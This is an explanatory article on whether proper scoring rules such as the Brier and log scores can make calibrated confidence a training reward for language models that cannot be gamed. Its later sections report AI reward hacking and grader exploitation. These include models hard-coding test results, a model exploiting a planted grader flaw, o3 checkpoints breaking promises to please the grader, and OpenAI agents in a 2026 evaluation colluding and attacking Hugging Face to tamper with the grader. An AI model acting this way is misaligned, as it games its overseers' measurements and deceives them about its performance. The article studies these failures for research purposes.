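# Can proper scoring rules make calibrated confidence a reward that cannot be gamed?

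## What is a proper scoring rule, and why might it resist gaming?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, the rule calculates a score from that number and whether it rained. Under some scoring rules, which statisticians call strictly proper, a forecaster can get the best average score only by stating the probability she believes. These rules come from weather forecasting, where a statistician proposed the first one in 1950. Economists and psychologists later used them to find out what people believe. AI researchers now build them into the rewards they use to train language models, hoping to produce models whose stated confidence can be trusted.

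### A model that states its confidence

Suppose a language model answers a question and then states its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that its answer is correct. A grader compares the answer with a reference, and the outcome y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The success probability p is the probability that the answer is correct, given the information available. It describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power. (In another sense p is always 0 or 1, because an answer on the page is already right or wrong.) The same notation covers forecasts, with y = 1 if the event happens.

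Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model of this kind, which reasons in text, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. They use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's outputs and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) formulates the goal as high average reward, and scoring rules also favour honesty on average. The algorithm in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group.

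Developers usually train models on mathematics and factual questions with a correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a mistake, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models that began well calibrated became overconfident after reinforcement learning. To address this, they use a calibration reward, which is a training reward that includes a scoring rule for stated confidence.

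Any reward might be open to reward hacking, a term *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses for behaviour that maximises the measured reward while the true objective gets worse. The examples in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) include an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race, and language models that pass a programmer's tests by hard-coding the expected results.

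### Calibration, and two ways to measure confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency, so that, for example, 70% of the cases given 70% come true. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, published a table of 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast probability was 80% or more. Still, it rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecasts contained information, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

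Expected calibration error (ECE) measures such a mismatch. To compute it, we sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 40 answers at 50%, of which 20 are correct. The gap is 0.15 in the 90% bin and zero in the 50% bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

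AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ordering of the confidences instead. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half, so chance level is 0.5. For the 100 answers above, it is about 0.63. Halving every stated confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. A model that states its overall success rate for every question is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

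ECE and AUROC are computed over a whole batch of answers. A single answer given at 70% confidence is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated, whether it is right or wrong. The reinforcement learning described above needs a number for each response, which a scoring rule provides.

### What makes a rule strictly proper

Write S(q, y) for the score of a stated confidence q when the outcome is y. If the success probability is p, the expected score is

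p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is strictly proper if, for every p, this quantity is best only at q = p. It is merely proper if other values of q can tie with q = p but none can beat it. The correctness reward is merely proper, because every q receives the same reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a less trivial example, a rule that awards 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Honesty is optimal under this rule, but a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

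The two best-known strictly proper rules are these:

- Brier score: (q − y)². Lower is better, so as a reward it carries a minus sign.
- Log score: the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, or y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q). Higher is better, and it has no lower limit.

(Some authors flip the sign of one or the other. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the literature uses both conventions.)

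The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the reported confidence does not affect it. The term (q − p)² is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else. Therefore, only honest reporting gives the lowest expected score.

For the log score, the expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is

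p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)),

which is positive as long as q is below p and negative once q is above it. The expected score climbs until q reaches p and falls from there.

Now let p = 0.7. The table gives the Brier score, the expected log score (natural logarithm), and the expected absolute error |q − y| for four possible reports.

| Stated confidence q | Brier if correct | Brier if wrong | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
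|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | **−0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | −∞ | **0.30** |

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 1 when it has a 70% chance of being right. Compared with reporting 0.7, this lowers its Brier penalty by 0.09 if it is right and raises it by 0.51 if it is wrong. On average, the exaggeration raises the penalty by 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09 per question. Under the log score, the average penalty is infinite, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches 1.

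Absolute error is improper, although it looks like the more natural measure. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever p is below it. A model that minimises absolute error should therefore round every belief to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same fault in the linear score, which for a yes-or-no event equals one minus the absolute error, and they warn that its appeal is only intuitive.

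In 2026 Ma and colleagues proposed a training reward equal to minus the absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) argues that because this reward is not proper, the model does not necessarily have an incentive to be calibrated. Smoothing may well weaken the pull towards confidences of 0 and 1, since accuracy averaged over many attempts is closer to the model's true probability of being correct than a single outcome is. The size of this effect depends on the smoothing, and the reward lacks a proper rule's general guarantee that reporting the true probability maximises the expected reward.

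There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and each can be represented by a graph of an honest forecaster's expected reward against p. For the Brier rule, with its minus sign, this reward is −p(1 − p), a curve that falls from 0 at either end to −0.25 in the middle. If the forecaster instead reports a fixed q whatever the value of p, the expected reward is a straight line that touches the curve at p = q and lies below it everywhere else. The vertical gap between the line and the curve is the expected reward lost by misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of the statistician Leonard Savage's result that, apart from some technical conditions, every strictly convex curve (one that bends upwards throughout) yields a strictly proper rule in this way, and every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve.

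### Where the idea came from

These rules were originally designed to resist gaming. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to design a scheme that never influenced a forecaster in an undesirable way, but said probability forecasts were one case where it could apparently be done. He wrote that a forecaster would soon learn he was "fooling nobody but himself" if he tried to beat the score by giving only probabilities of zero and one.

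The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness. In a letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) recalled that it began with the problem of how to pay a weatherman so that he tells his employer the probabilities he actually holds.

Savage's 1971 paper turned the rules into a general method for eliciting personal probabilities. In it, he reports that people who had experimented with proper scoring rules generally felt that frequent practice made them quicker and more accurate at finding their own probabilities, though he admitted that this would be hard to test. The passage is reprinted in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, Sono's (2006) commentary on the paper's closing section. Training a model with a calibration reward is much like this practice with scoring rules, repeated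 over thousands of questions. The AI papers usually take their theory from Gneiting and Raftery (2007), who extended the characterisation of proper rules far beyond yes-or-no events.

### The argument that calibration cannot be gamed

Most training rewards are proxies. For example, a developer who wants a program that works may reward one that passes the tests, but the tests miss some requirements. Training can then reinforce programs that pass without meeting those requirements. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how an error that was rare in the original model can become common, because optimisation increasingly favours whatever the score overvalues. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), research on the law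 agrees that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure, and that the cause is the proxy rather than the optimiser's intentions.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* acknowledges that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs. A strictly proper scoring rule seems to be a case where this can be proved. The developer wants the model's stated confidence, q, to equal p, the probability it should have stated. Nobody can observe p for a single question, but the expected Brier score is (q − p)² plus a term that does not depend on q. A grader who knows only whether the answer was right therefore penalizes the model, on average, for exactly the squared difference between q and p, without needing access to the model's beliefs or a way to detect lies.

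The rule also doesn't depend on secrecy. A model that has seen a programmer's tests can write code to fit them, but all it can learn from the Brier formula is that it should report p. In this sense, *Scoring rule*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety, says that a forecaster maximises her payoff by reporting her beliefs accurately "rather than by gaming the system".

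The expected Brier score also has no local optimum away from the honest report where training could get stuck. For a fixed p, the expected score depends only on the distance between q and p, so any change in q that improves it must bring q closer to p.

Greater ability also seems to make gaming less attractive. Suppose a model has been stating 0.7 for a large group of questions, correctly on average, and then learns to tell apart two equal halves of the group, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. Expected reward improves under every strictly proper rule, because an honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex function of the probability. So the reward favours learning more as well as reporting truthfully, and a more capable model can gain more by improving its forecasts than by misreporting them.

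If all this carries over to training, calibration would be a rare exception to Goodhart's law. Developers normally have to watch for the point at which further training starts to corrupt the behaviour they wanted. With a calibration reward, they could optimise as hard as they liked, and each increase in reward would mean more honest confidence. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) makes a similar case for a reward based on the log score. It rewards a model for improving its predictions on a fixed test set, and the paper states how far that reward can exceed true improvement. However, this reward resists gaming partly because the test set is sealed, not just because of the scoring rule.

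The proof assumes a forecaster who chooses one number while p stays fixed. Training adjusts billions of weights at once, and the same weights produce the answer, the reasoning and the confidence. The proof therefore leaves open whether more optimisation still brings more honesty in training.

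## When does the guarantee hold, and what breaks it?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of an unhackable reward. It compares a proxy reward with the true reward, which expresses what the developer wants. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each output in each situation, so a language model with fixed weights is a policy. The two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

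One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot can gain reward by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, leaving the owner with one clean room instead of two. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a change of plan that raises the proxy can't reduce the number of clean rooms, so this proxy looks safe.

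The proxy stops being safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected reward of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to sometimes cleaning the attic therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every random policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

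The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to the result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Tossing a weighted coin between these two policies gives a scale from worst to best. Under each reward, any other policy matches some point on this scale. If the two points differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat that policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So the points coincide for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

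Language models sample their outputs, so random policies are the relevant ones. The theorem also covers policies that are already close to optimal, so comparing only those doesn't help.

### What this means for a scoring rule

A calibration reward trivially cannot be gamed if the goal is the expected score itself. But a developer wants something else, such as truthfulness, which can be measured by the squared gap (q − p)² between the model's stated confidence q and the probability p that its answer is correct. The expected Brier score is this gap plus p(1 − p), which does not depend on q. So if the model chooses only q, while the questions and answers stay fixed, the score and truthfulness rank all policies the same way, and it is a theorem that calibration cannot be gamed.

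The term p(1 − p) starts to matter when the model can influence p. Suppose one policy answers correctly 70% of the time and reports 0.7, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. Another answers correctly 95% of the time and reports 0.85, for an expected score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The underconfident policy gets a much better (lower) score although its reports are less truthful. Most users would still prefer it because it gives more right answers. But a model can also shrink p(1 − p) in ways that make it less useful, such as answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0.

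Even with p fixed, honest reporting can maximise two rewards that are still hackable relative to each other, because a change in the report can raise one and lower the other. If p = 0.9, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.9 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, while reporting 0.99 worsens it by only 0.0081, so 0.99 is the better report. Under the log score the losses are about 0.07 and 0.14, so 0.75 is better. If confident errors severely harm users, the log score may be closer to what the developer wants, and by that standard a model that moves from 0.75 to 0.99 under a Brier reward gets worse.

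Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts pairs of policies that training may never reach, and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than the policy the developer started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The underconfident policy probably wouldn't count as reward hacking under it, because further optimisation of the Brier score moves the policy's report from 0.85 to 0.95.

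On this more lenient view, the main question is whether the honest report is still the best one available. Whether training finds that report is a separate question. For the honest report to be best, the score must be the only payoff, the report must not affect the outcome, and the grader must record the outcome correctly.

### The score must be the only payoff

Suppose human raters like a confident tone, and a developer adds a bonus of λq to the Brier reward to please them. The expected reward is then

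−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + λq.

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is −2(q − p) + λ, which is zero at q = p + λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best report for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 to the bonus.

Any bonus for confidence, however small, moves the best report. Near the honest report, the Brier penalty grows with the square of the misreport while the bonus grows in proportion to it, so a slight exaggeration always raises the expected reward. Doubling the weight of the Brier term only halves the exaggeration. A developer who knew λ could subtract λ/2 from every report, but this fails near the top of the scale. With λ = 0.2, the model reports 1 for every answer with p above 0.9, and nobody can recover the differences among them. Under the log score, the same bonus moves the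 best report from 0.7 to about 0.74. It never moves a report to 1 unless p is 1, because a wrong answer reported at 1 would receive an infinite penalty.

A developer can also break the guarantee by changing how scores turn into payoffs. Under a proper rule, honest reporting maximises the expected score, but it may not maximise the expected value of a function of that score. Take the Brier reward in the form 1 − (q − y)², which runs from 0 to 1, and suppose the payoff is its square. This makes the forecaster what economists call risk-seeking. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then does best by reporting 3p − 1, cut off at 0 and 1. One who believes it is 0.6 should report 0.8, and one who believes it is above two thirds should claim certainty. If the payoff is instead the logarithm of the reward, the forecaster is risk-averse, and one who believes the probability is 0.7 should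 report about 0.62.

Forecasting tournaments encourage forecasters to take risks by giving prizes only to the top ranks. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for one prize, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but she gains by exaggerating because her reward is the prize, not her score.

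Real contestants reason this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) finds the same incentive in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, where prize money went to the top few places.

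Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition makes honesty strictly best. For any given set of outcomes there are only finitely many possible winners, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some reports must do equally well. They instead propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, the chance of winning can be one half plus half the difference between their scores. The forecaster who believes 0.8 then expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 49.4% of the time if she says 0.95. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice, because she can only win or lose and so wants the highest chance of winning.

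Developers who train several models and release the one with the best score are also running a tournament. On a small test set, an overconfident model can outscore a calibrated one by luck.

### The report must not change the outcome

McCarthy also stated this condition in a 1956 paper on properness, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). A forecast that influences its outcome is called performative.

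Suppose a widely read AI system forecasts whether a fundraising campaign will reach its target, and donors prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed. If the system reports a probability q, let the actual probability of success be 0.3 + 0.5q. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The table shows the forecaster's score for this and other reports.

| Report q | Probability of success p | Dishonesty (q − p)² | Unpredictability p(1 − p) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
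|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | **0.20** |

The expected score is 0.3 − 0.1q, where lower is better, so raising the report q always improves it. The best report is therefore 1, although the campaign then succeeds only 80% of the time. Overstating the probability makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy of the report worsens it. The log score rules out a report of 1 but still rewards overstatement, since its best report is about 0.82, at which the true probability is 0.71.

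Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, they construct cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other report has a higher expected score. They also show that such cases are the norm, because if the relation between report and outcome is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and optimal. The reason resembles the one for the confidence bonus. At a self-consistent forecast, a small misreport loses almost no score through inaccuracy, but it usually still changes how predictable the event is.

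The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the report and the true probability is at most the influence times the distance between the report and one half. In the fundraising case, where the influence is 0.5, the bound is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These are toy models with linear influence, so the average only suggests that the errors need not be negligible.

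Even among self-consistent forecasts, a scoring rule may not favor the one that leads to the better outcome. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. An honest forecaster would get the same expected Brier score, 0.09, for forecasting 10%, which leaves the bank fairly safe, as for forecasting 90%, which probably ruins it.

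One could instead ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance that each of two projects will succeed if the manager chooses it. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning can make the correct forecast well defined, because it no longer depends on what the forecaster says, but it does not make honesty optimal. Suppose the projects have success probabilities of 50% and 25%, and the manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks the 50% project, and the expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If he claims that this project has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the 25% project, and his honest forecast for it has an expected score of 0.19. Nobody observes how the rejected project would have turned out, so his false forecast is never scored. Boeken and colleagues also prove that scoring the chosen option's forecast with an ordinary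 proper rule does not work in general when the forecast can influence the choice in arbitrary ways.

There are several proposed repairs:

- The manager can pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen project does, and add a scoring rule too small to change which project the forecaster wants chosen. To set its size, the manager must know roughly how far apart the projects are in expected value.
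- The scorer can estimate p(1 − p) from repeated outcomes and subtract it, which leaves only the penalty for dishonesty. In the fundraising case, a report of 1 would then cost 0.04 and a report of 0.6 nothing. Boeken and colleagues' estimator for the Brier score needs at least two outcomes for each option that occurs.
- For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to self-consistency as one likes. The stakes under these rules differ exponentially between one part of the scale and another, which makes them impractical, and the authors prove that nothing comparable exists for three or more outcomes.
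- Training can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the report, then update them and repeat. Starting from 0.5, the fundraising forecast would move to 0.55, then 0.575, and so on towards 0.6.
- Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, lets the user audit forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in that model.

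The condition holds for much of the training described so far. If a model answers a mathematics question and then states its confidence, the confidence cannot change whether the answer matches the reference. Nor can a forecast change an event that has already happened. The condition could fail if the reward were based on live forecasts that people read and act on, because their actions could change the outcome.

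### Easier claims get better scores

A model that cannot influence events may still influence which claims the grader scores. Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed. The model could name a year with a 70% chance of being right, or a century with a 95% chance. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the year and 0.0475 for the century. A grader that accepts both answers therefore rewards the vaguer one.

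Sempere and Lawsen work out this incentive for human forecasters who want a good average Brier score and can choose their questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% would make her average worse whatever happened, because even the favourable outcome gives a score above 0.09. Decision-makers may most need help with the questions she should skip.

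Adding up scores instead of averaging them changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. If silence counts as 0 and every forecast incurs a Brier penalty, the best policy is to say nothing. A reward of 0.25 minus the Brier score fixes that, because an honest forecast of p then has an expected reward of (p − 0.5)², which is never negative. But near-certain claims still have a higher expected reward than doubtful ones.

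We don't yet know whether calibration training pushes language models towards easy or vague claims. Developers usually choose the training questions, and a checker with a specific reference answer would reject a vague answer such as "the seventeenth century". The risk is probably greater in long answers, where the model decides which claims to make and how precise to be.

### The grader must record the truth

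The grader that records y may be an answer-matching program, a set of tests or another language model. Suppose it fails 5% of right answers and passes 20% of wrong ones. An answer with success probability p then passes with probability

0.95p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.75p,

and this is the best report. At p = 0.5 it is 0.575. The best report is too high whenever p is below 0.8 and too low whenever p is above it.

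Random errors like these do less damage to a correctness reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, explains that random errors shrink the expected difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer by a constant factor (0.75 in this example). The answer most likely to be right still earns the most, and GRPO cancels the constant 0.2 when it compares answers within a group. The 0.2 doesn't cancel for stated confidence, because it is part of the number that the model learns to report.

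Graders can make more errors than in this example. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grader in the same study rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the errors were random, the best reports would be as follows.

| Success probability p | Best report, example grader | Best report, rule-based checker | Best report, language-model grader |
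|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

A developer who knew the error rates could convert the reports back into true probabilities, since a higher true probability always produces a higher report. But error rates differ between questions, so a single conversion formula would not fit them all. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

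Researchers disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, although some models collapse at noise levels that others tolerate. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some of the most optimistic results come from a mistake. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong reference answers and found that at least 16% were right. When they removed those and trained a model on wrong answers alone, its accuracy was 8–10% lower than that of a model trained on clean data. In a task that turns questions into database queries, ordinary human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

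The kind of error in the references explains much of the disagreement. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong references came from mistakes made by the same model they then trained, so training reinforced errors the model already tended to make. Their experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, but a calibration reward based on such references would favour high confidence in those errors.

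The worst grader errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In a controlled arithmetic experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted a flaw in the grader so that it accepted any response containing a certain word. The model ended up answering 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. With a calibration reward, a model that had found such a flaw would score best by reporting a confidence of 1, since its responses would always pass. The training records would show a perfect Brier score and zero calibration error, even though nearly all its answers were wrong. A calibration reward may even strengthen the incentive to exploit the flaw, because a model earns more when it is certain of passing than when it reports honest doubt about a hard question.

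### Models that side with the grader

A capable model may learn to distinguish correct answers from answers the grader will accept. When the two differ, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting the probability that the grader will accept its answer. There is now some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to what they predict the grader will reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of fictional documents they had written. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used fine-tuning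 instead of stating these preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At the earlier of two checkpoints, the copy that believed the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty did so 24% of the time. At the later checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Preferences about coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, also shifted towards the grader's.

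The experiment suggests that a model could treat calibration as something the grader rewards instead of as a way of telling users the truth. But it did not involve stated confidence, the trend varied between tasks, and safety training might have changed the result. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that even a perfect grader would not solve the problem, because a model that tries to please the grader may behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

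In July 2026, OpenAI agents went further and sought out information about the automatic grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

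Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, and the investigators had to rely on AI to sift through it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they used one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, and that they were not confident they would have noticed a deceptive analysis. The article also reports that some of the agents' tasks were impossible, which may have made cheating more attractive than in ordinary training.

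These agents were trying to pass a test, not to look calibrated, but a scoring rule would not have removed the incentive to tamper. An agent that controls the recorded outcome can make every answer count as correct, report a confidence of 1 and get a perfect Brier score. If its answer has probability p of being correct, tampering improves its expected score over honest reporting by p(1 − p) per question, which is at most 0.25. Under a correctness reward, the gain is 1 − p, which can approach 1. A reward that adds the two gives the agent both gains, so its safety depends on preventing the agent from tampering with the grader.

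## What have calibration rewards achieved in language models?

A correctness reward does not penalize guessing and ignores stated confidence, so it does not train a model to lower inflated confidence. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The trained model answered 63% of test questions correctly but stated a confidence above 90% almost every time.

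The model was also overconfident before training, when it answered only 40% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.53. Correctness training reduced the ECE to 0.37 because accuracy rose while confidence stayed close to 1. The model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers added the beginning of a sentence about confidence to its output and let it fill in the number. The ECE of 0.37 therefore mostly shows what happens when training does not target confidence.

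### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A format reward encourages the model to give its reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence in that order. The main reward is

y − (q − y)²,

which is the correctness reward minus the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0.75 at a confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer earns −1 at full confidence, −0.25 at 0.5 and 0 at a confidence of 0. If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns −0.4 on average and reporting 0.3 earns 0.09. So guessing still pays, but only if the model admits that it is guessing. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability.

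To give the model something to be unsure about, the researchers removed evidence from the training questions. Each of the 20,000 questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions kept both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. One question with no supporting evidence asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The correctness-trained model wrote that he was American. The RLCR model noticed that the remaining paragraphs listed French and Italian films, answered "French" and gave a confidence of 0.4. (The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so a grader that requires an exact match would reject both.)

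For each question, GRPO sampled 32 responses and compared their rewards. Suppose two responses give the same wrong answer, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.4. Their rewards are −0.81 and −0.16, so training favours the second. If the answer were right, training would favour the first. Over many similar questions, these opposing effects balance when the stated confidence q equals the success probability p. The model can therefore learn p without being shown it, provided it can recognise which questions are similar. The model saw each training question only once, which left little opportunity to memorise individual outcomes.

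The table compares results on HotpotQA. The separate classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained to read the correctness-trained model's responses and estimate the chance that each was right. The linear probe makes the same estimate from the model's internal activations.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE with evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
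| Original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

RLCR did not measurably reduce accuracy, given a margin of error of about three percentage points. Its ECE of 0.03 was measured on test questions with all the evidence present. On questions with evidence removed, as in training, the ECE was 0.08, but the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.80.

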